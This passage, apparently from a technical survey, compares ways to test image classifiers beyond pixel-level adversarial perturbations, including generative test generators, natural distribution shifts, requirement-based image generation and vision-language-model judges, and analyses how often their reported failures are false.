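One experiment generated pixel tests and new tests that made two ordinary networks, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet50, fail. The same tests were then run on two versions of ResNet50 that other researchers had trained to resist pixel perturbations, one within an ℓ2 ball of radius 3 and the other within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255. If the two kinds of test revealed the same faults, the robust networks should do about equally well on both.

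The last column of the table corrects for changed labels. In the earlier experiments, human judges found that about 20% of the tests no longer showed the seed's label. If the same is true here, and the robust networks count as wrong on all of those tests, their accuracy on the remaining tests is the reported accuracy divided by 0.8.

| Tests made for | Robust network | Right on pixel tests | Right on new tests | Right on new tests, corrected |
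|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | ℓ2 | 56% | 27% | 34% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | ℓ∞ | 53% | 24% | 30% |
| ResNet50 | ℓ2 | 36% | 25% | 31% |
| ResNet50 | ℓ∞ | 32% | 22% | 28% |

After the correction, the gap for EfficientNet-B4 is still more than 20 percentage points. The gap for ResNet50 shrinks from about 10 points to about 5, so changed labels could explain much of it. The 20% rate of changed labels may be too high for ImageNet, since every image in Riccio and Tonella's small sample of ImageNet images from this method kept its label.

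The 2021 paper also lacks a control, since it doesn't report the robust networks' accuracy on the unaltered seeds. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how many of the wrong answers the perturbations caused. The 2020 study by Dunn and colleagues lists the same two networks' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as 57.9% and 55.5%. (It prints the ℓ2 limit as 0.3 instead of 3, probably by mistake, because both papers report about 35% accuracy under attack.) The networks therefore get more than four in ten ordinary photographs wrong, and some of their failures on the new tests may have nothing to do with the perturbations.

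The same figures strengthen one part of the result. The robust networks scored 56% and 53% on the pixel tests for EfficientNet-B4, almost as high as their ordinary accuracy, which suggests that those perturbations hardly affected them. On the new tests, their scores fell to about half their ordinary accuracy. The seeds aren't ordinary photographs, and they may be easier than average because EfficientNet-B4 had classified all of them correctly. But if both kinds of test started from similar seeds, difficult seeds would lower both scores and could not explain the gap between them.

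The new tests may simply be harder for any network, because they change the picture much more. Running them on another ordinary network of similar accuracy would have helped settle this. The transfer test is fairly good evidence that adversarial training leaves many of these failures in place, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of test never find the same fault.

### Robust to pixels, fragile to shapes

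Adversarial training may even make networks more vulnerable to some larger changes. In the 2020 study, Dunn and colleagues measured how large a change inside the generator had to be to make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Higher numbers mean a more robust network, but they are comparable only within a column because layers have different scales.

| Network | Coarse changes (first six layers) | Middle six layers | Fine changes (last six layers) |
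|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50 trained on ℓ2 perturbations | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50 trained on ℓ∞ perturbations | 29 | 22 | 102 |

The robust networks withstood much larger fine changes than the ordinary ResNet50, but coarse changes about a third as large fooled them. Five people voted on whether the images had kept their labels, and the pattern also holds when images that lost their labels are not counted as failures. A possible explanation is that ordinary networks rely mainly on fine features such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore these, so it depends more on coarse features, including unreliable ones such as the colour of the background.

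The robust networks were also less accurate, which may have left them closer to a wrong answer on many seeds. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the same networks were the hardest to fool with fine changes. On MNIST, adversarial training made no difference to how easily coarse changes fooled the networks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) agrees with earlier work that found adversarial training can make networks less reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

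### Natural changes

New photographs, like generated images, can test a network outside the ball, and they avoid the doubts about generators and changed labels. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 ImageNet networks on several collections of unaltered photographs and video frames that differed from the standard test set. One, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the process that produced the original test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in a variety of scenes.

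More accurate networks tend to do better on every collection, so a simple comparison would mistake accuracy for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore used the ordinary networks to predict accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard ones. They call the difference between a network's actual and predicted accuracy its effective robustness,

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ the accuracy on the new one, and β the prediction. If networks with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 70% on the new photographs, one that reaches 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

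Robustness to ℓp perturbations hardly predicted effective robustness. The correlation was −0.05 for ImageNetV2, −0.26 for ObjectNet, and 0.30 and 0.36 for two collections of single video frames. Only training on much more data helped across several collections, and it helped only a little and not every time.

Adversarial training helped with changes that resemble small perturbations. Taori and colleagues scored networks on the worst frame in short stretches of video whose neighbouring frames look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks did 6.7 points better than predicted on one collection of videos and 4.9 points better on the other. But these networks were less accurate to begin with. Among versions of ResNet50, their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points below the ordinary version's in one collection and 0.7 points below in the other. The ordinary network was therefore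 usually the better choice for accuracy on video.

The one clearer success was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained network did 22.7 points better there than predicted and 5.7 points better than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions lack the usual textures, so a network that has learned to ignore fine texture could well have an advantage.

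Five years later, a larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It compared 326 ImageNet networks and found no significant correlation between robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to corruptions, such as blur and compression, or to unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches. Some earlier studies had found a connection, but they used fewer and older networks.

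Hesse and colleagues also compared networks that differed mainly in their training. The robustness scores are shares of each network's ordinary accuracy, so a network that scores 0.50 keeps half of its ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Pixel attacks | Corruptions | Unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (11 networks) | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial (the same 11 designs) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
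| Ordinary (19 networks) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A longer recipe called A1 (the same 19 designs) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Adversarial training more than quadrupled the score for pixel attacks and left the other two nearly unchanged. Hesse and colleagues list better performance on unfamiliar images among its benefits, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 is not statistically significant. Since ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, the adversarially trained networks probably got slightly fewer of the unfamiliar images right overall. With the A1 recipe, a tester who looked only at pixel attacks would have seen a large improvement, even though the networks lost nearly all their ability to handle corrupted images.

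### Where robust networks and people disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and searched BigGAN's inputs for images that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 images, and ten people chose between the two labels for each.

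People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each network's answer matched that choice only 49% to 51% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because each person chose between two networks' differing answers and so matched exactly one of them. The informative result is that no network matched people much more often than the others, which the design would have allowed.

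A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks that resisted pixel attacks best didn't agree with people noticeably more often. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training images and doesn't directly guide where the boundaries between categories should lie elsewhere. They tested no ordinary networks, so the study doesn't show whether adversarial training makes a network agree with people more or less.

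### The case for pixel tests

Pixel tests are still useful, because a tool that changes only visible features also misses some faults. Dunn and colleagues expect networks to rely mainly on features that mean nothing to people, since training rewards whatever separates the labels. They write that testing only for features people understand is good but not enough, and they cite adversarial examples as evidence that networks depend too much on details nobody can see. A search inside a small ball can directly reveal a network's dependence on a faint pattern of pixel values, which mirroring a mug or clouding a sky won't do.

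Pixel tests also don't depend on what a generator has learned to produce. Generative adversarial networks sometimes leave out whole kinds of image in their training data, and a generator that never produces images of lemons with leaves can't test a network on such images. Dunn and colleagues warned in 2020 that testers must not rely on the group's method alone.

A network's reliance on invisible features matters more in some settings than in others. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature can be extremely sensitive to tiny adversarial perturbations but not to ordinary changes in contrast, noise or compression. A medical network that relies on such a feature may fail every pixel test and still work well on images from a new scanner. A tester would have to run the network on those images to find out.

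Security is different because an attacker who can edit an image file needs only one perturbation that works, even if a camera would almost never produce it. Taori and colleagues worried that readers would use their results to argue for giving up research on adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem.

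## Other ways to obtain the right answer

A tester who goes beyond faint pixel changes needs another reason to trust the expected answer. DeepXplore relies on agreement among several networks. Other tools rely on hand-picked changes, models that generate realistic images, written requirements, or a vision-language model that evaluates each test. All of these methods can test images outside the ℓp ball.

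### Transformations chosen by hand

The simplest alternative is to list changes that people consider too minor to affect the correct label. A stop sign is still a stop sign in light fog or when the camera tilts by a few degrees. Fog changes nearly every pixel value, but a tester who knows what fog does to a picture can keep the original label.

DeepTest, which Tian, Pei and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this idea to networks that steer cars. It alters camera images, for example by brightening, blurring or rotating them, and checks whether the steering angle stays about the same. This is a metamorphic relation, so testers don't need to know the correct angle. The relation is only approximate, because a rotated view of the road can call for slightly different steering.

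ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 19 kinds of corruption to labelled photographs, including noise, blur and changes in brightness. Each kind has five fixed levels of severity. The corrupted photographs keep their original labels, so the tester can measure how far accuracy falls.

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. Arif and colleagues designed TESTNAV to search combinations of corruptions. For images, they used four from ImageNet-C (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at six levels from 0 (absent) to 5, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. TESTNAV scores each combination on how much the network's accuracy drops and on input fidelity, which is how closely the corrupted images resemble the originals.

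The second score, fidelity, is needed because ruining the pictures also lowers accuracy. TESTNAV looks for the combinations with the best trade-offs between the two scores. It ranks a combination that lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points at a fidelity of 0.8 above one that lowers it by 25 points at a fidelity of 0.7, which is worse on both scores. A combination that lowers accuracy by 40 points at a fidelity of 0.6 remains of interest because it lowers accuracy more than the other two.

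To check the search, Arif and colleagues ran all 1,296 combinations on each of 10,000 images. Only 27 combinations offered a best trade-off, and 18 of those used two or more corruptions at once, so a tester who applied one corruption at a time would have missed them. Across its image, text and code tasks, TESTNAV found every best trade-off after trying between 36% and 89% of the combinations, so it sometimes saves little work.

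Fidelity serves the same purpose as ε in a pixel test, and it depends just as much on the choice of measure. The count of 18 comes from SSIM, which compares each altered image with its original in brightness, contrast and structure. With KID, which compares the whole set of altered images with the whole set of originals, 23 of the 27 best trade-offs used several corruptions. Both scores summarize the test set, so a good score can hide individual images that have become unreadable. Arif and colleagues do not report having people check the labels, so the share of false failures is unknown.

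*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses measurements of people, rather than the designer's guess, to decide how much an image may change. If a change doesn't affect a person's answer, it shouldn't affect the network's. To set a limit for fog, a tester would show people photographs in increasingly thick fog and find the point at which their answers get worse. The network then has to cope with any fog thinner than that.

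Setting the limit by experiment is better than choosing a norm bound because it looks small enough. However, each kind of change requires its own experiment, and the result may not apply to a task with different images. A limit based on average performance can also be wrong for a single image. For example, fog that leaves most photographs recognizable may completely hide a distant bird.

### Searching a space of realistic images

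A list contains only the changes someone thought of. A test generator can instead search the images that a generative model produces. The tester then relies on the model rather than a pixel limit to keep the images realistic.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes Sinvad, which changes an image's latent representation, rebuilds the image from it, and feeds the result to the network under test. When Kang and colleagues ran a similar search directly on pixel values, without limiting how far it could move from a seed image, the resulting images looked like static.

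A realistic image may not have a clear label. Kang and colleagues used Sinvad to look for images near the boundary between two categories, and wanted people to find them confusing too. More than 500 people gave about 18,000 judgements on 800 images. They rated Sinvad's images as more confusing than those from other methods and took longer to judge them. This suggested that the search follows differences people can see instead of adding noise. It also helps explain why Riccio and Tonella found that Sinvad rarely kept the label of a house number.

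Ambiguous images can still be useful. Kang and colleagues used Sinvad to find which pairs of labels a network confuses most easily, and these roughly matched the pairs that look alike to people, such as 4 and 9. When they deliberately mixed up some training labels, the method exposed the problem sooner than the ordinary test set did. Neither use requires knowing the correct label of any single generated image, though a tester would need that label to report that a particular answer is wrong.

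### Why wider reach weakens the label

The difficulty is clearest in Mimicry, a later tool. It generates an image and finds the network's second most likely label for it. It then generates another image with that label and mixes the internal representations of the two images, searching for a mixture that changes the network's answer.

Suppose the first image shows a hen and the second a cock. As the cock's share rises from 0% to 100%, the picture gradually changes from hen to cock, and people switch their answer at 50%. If the network switches at 40%, it is wrong between 40% and 50%, and Mimicry can report a real failure there. If the network switches at 60%, the first image that changes its answer already looks like a cock to people, so the failure Mimicry reports is false. The network's real mistakes are between 50% and 60%, where it still answers "hen" and passes the test.

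A small ℓp ball usually keeps the search well within the set of images that people would label the same way as the original. A generator that can produce every category has no such limit, because a search through its internal space can move from any label to any other. Dunn and colleagues therefore limit the size of the change inside the generator. But a limit large enough to allow a change in a dog's pose may also allow the dog to become a wolf.

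*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* measured this trade-off with a generator taken from Mimicry. It used a standard technique called truncation, which moves each internal representation *w* towards the average one, *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*).

At ψ = 1 the representation doesn't change, and at ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. For each setting, two assessors then judged whether 25 failure-inducing images were valid examples of their original category. Diversity in the table is the average perceptual distance between the images they accepted.

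| Dataset | Accepted, no truncation | Accepted, ψ = 0.6 | Diversity, no truncation | Diversity, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44% | 80% | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 92% | 96% | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Acceptance rose and diversity fell on all three datasets. With 25 images per setting, the gains on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 could easily be chance, but the gain on MNIST is harder to dismiss. Stronger truncation didn't help further on MNIST, where acceptance fell back to 68% at ψ = 0.5.

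### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Such models can produce detailed photographs, which earlier generators such as Sinvad's often could not. GIFTbench recombines a diffusion model's internal representations of different images, adds noise to them, and keeps the versions that come closest to making the network under test fail. It has little control over what changes in the picture.

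Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, introduced a more controlled method called HyNeA:

1. Generate an image with a chosen label, such as "pizza", and check that the network under test recognises it.
2. Attach a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model. The copy has no effect at first.
3. Choose a wrong label as the target.
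4. Compute a loss that adds the pixel distance from the first image to a penalty for not giving the target label.
5. Follow the gradient back through the network and the whole diffusion process, and adjust the copy to lower the loss.
6. Generate the image again, and repeat from step 4 until the network's answer changes.

The pixel distance in step 4 is the ℓ2 size of the change, so HyNeA still discourages large pixel changes but doesn't forbid them.

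Following gradients lets the search run the network under test far fewer times. On ImageNet, HyNeA needed an average of about 25 runs per image, while Mimicry needed about 2,500. The difference in time is much smaller because each step through the diffusion model is slow. On three ImageNet networks, HyNeA averaged 64 to 98 seconds per test and Mimicry averaged 109 to 121.

HyNeA changed the network's answer in every test. Weissl and colleagues call this a misclassification rate of 100%, but it counts all changed answers, including any that changed because the picture now showed something different. The starting label also doesn't always come from a person. For photographs of faces, the network's own answer for the first image is used as the expected answer to questions such as whether someone is wearing a hat. If that answer was wrong, the changed answer may be correct but still count as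 a misclassification.

Weissl and colleagues measured how often the label still applied by asking people whether the ImageNet pictures contained an object of the original category. They obtained 20 valid responses, split between two sets of images.

| Tool | Images rated | Original object present | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Structural similarity to the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.74–0.78 |
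| GIFTbench | 4 | 46% | 0.44 | 0.35–0.57 |
| Mimicry | 20 | 29% | 0.39 | 0.19–0.21 |

The last column gives the averages for the three networks under test. The tool that stayed closest to its first image also kept the object most often, as expected from the trade-off between reach and labels. Pixel distance in the loss can't fully explain this result, because Weissl and colleagues gave Mimicry the same loss terms for this comparison. The tools also use different generators, and a better generator may lose the object in fewer images.

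The raters did not agree closely. Weissl and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their value was 0.34, which by convention counts as "fair". The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is large enough to survive this, but the 79% is not a precise figure. GIFTbench's 46% rests on only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears.

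The raters also checked a weaker condition than label preservation. A picture can contain a pizza but show something else more prominently, and the network's new answer may then be acceptable. Therefore, probably at least a fifth of HyNeA's reports on ImageNet are false.

### Requirements as prompts

The tools described so far start from one image and check whether its label is still correct. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from written requirements, each in the form "if the precondition holds, then the network shall satisfy the postcondition". The precondition describes the image and becomes the prompt for an image generator, while the postcondition describes the acceptable outputs and becomes the oracle.

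| What the picture must show | What the network may answer |
|---|---|
| A very thick 3 | "3" |
| One real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | any of ImageNet's 59 labels for birds |
| A vehicle less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane | anything except acceleration |

The first requirement allows only one label. The second allows any label in a group, so a network that calls a robin a hen passes. The third, which comes from a Virginia traffic law against following too closely, requires only that the car not speed up and doesn't specify how hard it should brake. The second and third oracles are therefore unsound, but they are complete if the picture and the requirement are right.

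A general image generator was not good enough at following the prompts. When Mozumder and colleagues prompted one called Flux with driving requirements, some images showed cars coming the wrong way or had shifted the camera's viewpoint. They therefore trained a small add-on to Flux for each requirement:

1. Describe every training image with a fixed list of terms, such as "within 10 metres" or "has feathers". Software measures the digits and analyses the road scenes, and a vision-language model describes the faces and animals.
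2. Select the images that satisfy the precondition.
3. Train the add-on on those images, which took between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset.
4. Generate new images from the same precondition and check the network's output against the postcondition.

The expected answer is right only if the generated image meets the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues checked this first with classifiers, one for each term. According to the classifiers, 91.9% of the images for 19 requirements on digits, faces and driving met their preconditions. The average for driving was lower, at 82.3%.

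These classifiers also make mistakes. The one for wavy hair was right only 70.8% of the time, partly because people had mislabelled some of its training photographs. For a requirement about driving in the leftmost lane, the classifiers accepted 65% of the images. But when Mozumder and colleagues looked at a sample that included rejected images, all but one clearly seemed to meet the condition. The 91.9% could therefore be too low or too high for any particular requirement.

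Several of them also looked at 30 failing images from each of ten cases in which more than 10% of the tests failed. They disagreed about whether an image met its precondition only 1.7% of the time, and they report false positive rates below 11.5%.

That figure is the share of failing tests multiplied by the share of those failures whose image was unsuitable, so it is a share of all tests, including those that passed. A developer who has to investigate the failures needs to know what share of the failures are false, which can be a very different number.

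One driving requirement, that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead, had a false positive rate of 11.3%. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 of the failing images, and all of them did have a vehicle that close. The network was therefore right not to accelerate, and as far as the sample shows, every reported failure was false. After they retrained the add-on without images of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also false.

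A case study on ImageNet shows the same effect, but less strongly. For the requirement about insects, Mozumder and colleagues estimate a false positive rate of 2.3%, and none of the networks failed more than 6.3% of these tests on average. If they calculated the false positive rate in the same way as before, more than a third of the reported failures were false.

A requirement can also be wrong when the picture is right. Another driving rule required the car to slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The network broke this rule very often, but the red lights in the failing images were far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues count these as true failures and suggest limiting the rule to lights within, say, 25 metres. A driver would probably blame the test rather than the network. Writing the rule down at least made the mistake visible, which a label copied from a seed would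 not have done.

Some failures arise because the requirement leaves something out. Many of the insect pictures that all three ImageNet networks got "wrong" were labeled as flowers. One of these pictures, which a model generated from a sentence, shows a moth on a large daisy. The requirement did not say that the insect had to be the only prominent object, so the picture again has more than one correct label.

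### A vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in words, so a tester can simply ask it whether a network's output is right. The judge in VLTest has an easier task than that. Duan and colleagues give it the seed and the seed's known answer, and it makes two checks in separate calls:

1. It compares the altered input with the seed, without seeing the tested model's output, and decides whether the old answer still holds. It can answer "preserved", "changed" or "invalid", or abstain.
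2. It then sees the output and decides whether it is correct for the altered input.

VLTest reports a failure only if the first result is "preserved" and the second is "incorrect". Hiding the output during the first check prevents the judge from adjusting the expected answer to fit it.

In one VLTest example, the seed is a picture of brown doughnuts with a question about their colour. VLTest shifts the shading and rewords the question, and the model under test answers "yellow". The table shows this case and three invented variations on it.

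| The altered picture shows | Output | First check | Second check | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown doughnuts | "yellow" | preserved | incorrect | yes |
| brown doughnuts | "chocolate-coloured" | preserved | correct | no |
| yellow doughnuts | "yellow" | changed | correct | no |
| no recognisable object | "yellow" | invalid | – | no |

A tool that only compared the output with "brown" would report all four.

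In the main experiment, the judge examined 148,314 suspected failures. In 14.8% of them the correct answer had changed, 2.1% were invalid or left the judge undecided, and in 1.4% the output was correct but worded differently. The confirmation rate was higher when VLTest had altered only the picture (86% to 92%, depending on the model) and lowest when it had altered both the picture and the text (75% to 83%). In 8.3% of the cases with both edits, neither edit alone changed the correct answer, but the two together did.

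The results also show that wrong labels are concentrated among reported failures. VLTest uses an automatic filter to discard edited pictures that look too different from the seed. According to the judge, 95.4% of the pictures that passed the filter kept their answer. Yet 8% to 14% of the suspected failures from picture edits alone were not confirmed.

Duan and colleagues compared the judge with nine graduate students. Two students labelled each input independently, and a third settled disagreements. They worked in the same order as the judge and didn't know its verdict. This comparison produced the 88.8% to 94.6% agreement mentioned earlier, which varies with the task and the kind of failure. The students also agreed with 85% to 95% of a sample of the judge's rejections.

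Suppose that typical values from these ranges, 91% and 90%, apply to 1,000 suspected failures. The judge confirms 817, of which 743 are real, and rejects 183, of which 18 are real. It therefore raises the share of reports that are real from about 76% to 91%, but misses 18 of the 761 real failures. This is a clear improvement, although about one in eleven confirmed reports is still false.

The judge is less useful for catching missed errors, because VLTest can report a failure only if the output differs from the seed's answer. If an edit turns the doughnuts yellow and the model still outputs "brown", the test passes. Having the judge check every passing test as well would catch some of these errors, but it would require far more calls to the judge.

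Knowing the old answer may also bias the judge towards keeping it. Duan and colleagues raise this possibility, and missed changes were among the errors the students found. When a suspected failure has both edits, the judge also checks each edit on its own, even if the model kept the seed's answer for that edit. In 2.8% of these cases, the judge decided that the seed's answer still held for at least one of the single edits, but then marked that same answer as incorrect.

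### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Like any pseudo-oracle, a judge may share mistakes with the system under test. Suppose a tested model misreads 10% of the altered pictures and the judge misreads 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread only 0.5% of the pictures, and the judge could overlook about one in twenty of the model's failures. If the judge misreads only pictures that the model misreads in the same way, it could overlook half of the model's failures.

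In VLTest, a mistake shared by the tested model and the judge would usually hide a failure. Suppose both models classify an edited image of a dog as a cat, but people still see a dog. The judge then treats "cat" as the new correct answer and rejects the report. A false alarm occurs if the edit really does turn the dog into a cat and the tested model classifies it correctly, but the judge still classifies it as a dog.

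Duan and colleagues chose a judge, Llama 4 Maverick, from a different family than any of the models they tested. Their filters also read images with a different component from those in the tested models. These precautions are sensible, but models from different companies can be trained on much of the same material. Duan and colleagues did not measure how often the judge and a tested model made the same mistake. The judge's agreement with students includes these shared mistakes but does not separate them from other errors.

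The judge's confidence does not always show which verdicts a person should check. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) asked two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide from 1,032 videos whether a robot arm had completed its task. Half of the videos showed failures. Both models were mostly confident and gave stable answers, but their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. A tester who sent only the uncertain verdicts to a person would have missed many of the errors.

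Saurabh and colleagues also tried four open-source models in a small pilot. All four answered "successful" for every video. Since half the videos in the results showed successes, this gave a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F-measure of 0.67. That F-measure can look respectable, but a judge that gives the same answer for every video is useless as an oracle. Newer models may well do better, but a tester has to check a judge against human judgments on the same task before relying on it.

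A judge need not be more capable than the model it tests, because it has information that the model lacks. It can compare the altered picture with the original, whose answer is already confirmed, and this is often easier than answering from the altered picture alone. The same model could do both jobs, although its mistakes in the two roles would then be as far from independent as possible.

Even with a judge, false reports make up a larger share of all reports as the tested model improves. Suppose that 5% of edits change the correct answer and the judge misses one change in ten. If the tested model gives the new correct answer every time, there are 5 false reports per 1,000 tests. With an error rate of 10% on the other inputs, 95% of the reports are real, but with an error rate of 0.5% only about half are. Keeping the reports equally trustworthy therefore requires a more accurate judge as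 the model improves.

The existing evidence doesn't settle how well a judge does when the tested model is as good as the judge. Duan and colleagues also ran VLTest on four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found failures in all of them, but the comparison with students covered only the specialised models in the main experiment. When the tested model is as good as the judge, the judge's verdict alone is a weak reason to call an answer wrong. The tester then has to rely on information that neither model supplied, such as a label that people confirmed, a record of exactly what the edit changed, a written requirement, or a person's review of the disputed cases.

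The table compares these sources of a correct answer.

| Source of the answer | What the tester assumes | Reach | Cost | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made transformations | The listed changes leave the label intact | Only the changes on the list, alone or combined | Low for each test, but the number of combinations grows quickly | Not measured for TESTNAV |
| Limits from human performance | A network should cope with any change that people cope with | The same changes, up to the measured limit | An experiment with people for each kind of change | Depends on how much images differ from the average |
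| Generative models | The search keeps the original object | Shape, texture, position and background, as far as the generator can draw them | About 1 to 2 minutes per ImageNet test for HyNeA | Raters did not confirm the object in 21% of images for HyNeA, 54% for GIFTbench and 71% for Mimicry |
| Written requirements | The picture meets the precondition and the rule is right | Any condition that people can write and the generator can draw | About an hour of training per requirement, plus inspection | Classifiers rejected 8% of images; for one requirement, all 30 inspected failures were false |
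| Vision-language model as judge | The judge can tell whether the old answer still holds | Any altered input that the judge can compare with its seed | Two calls to the judge for each altered input it checks | Students rejected 5% to 11% of VLTest's reported failures |
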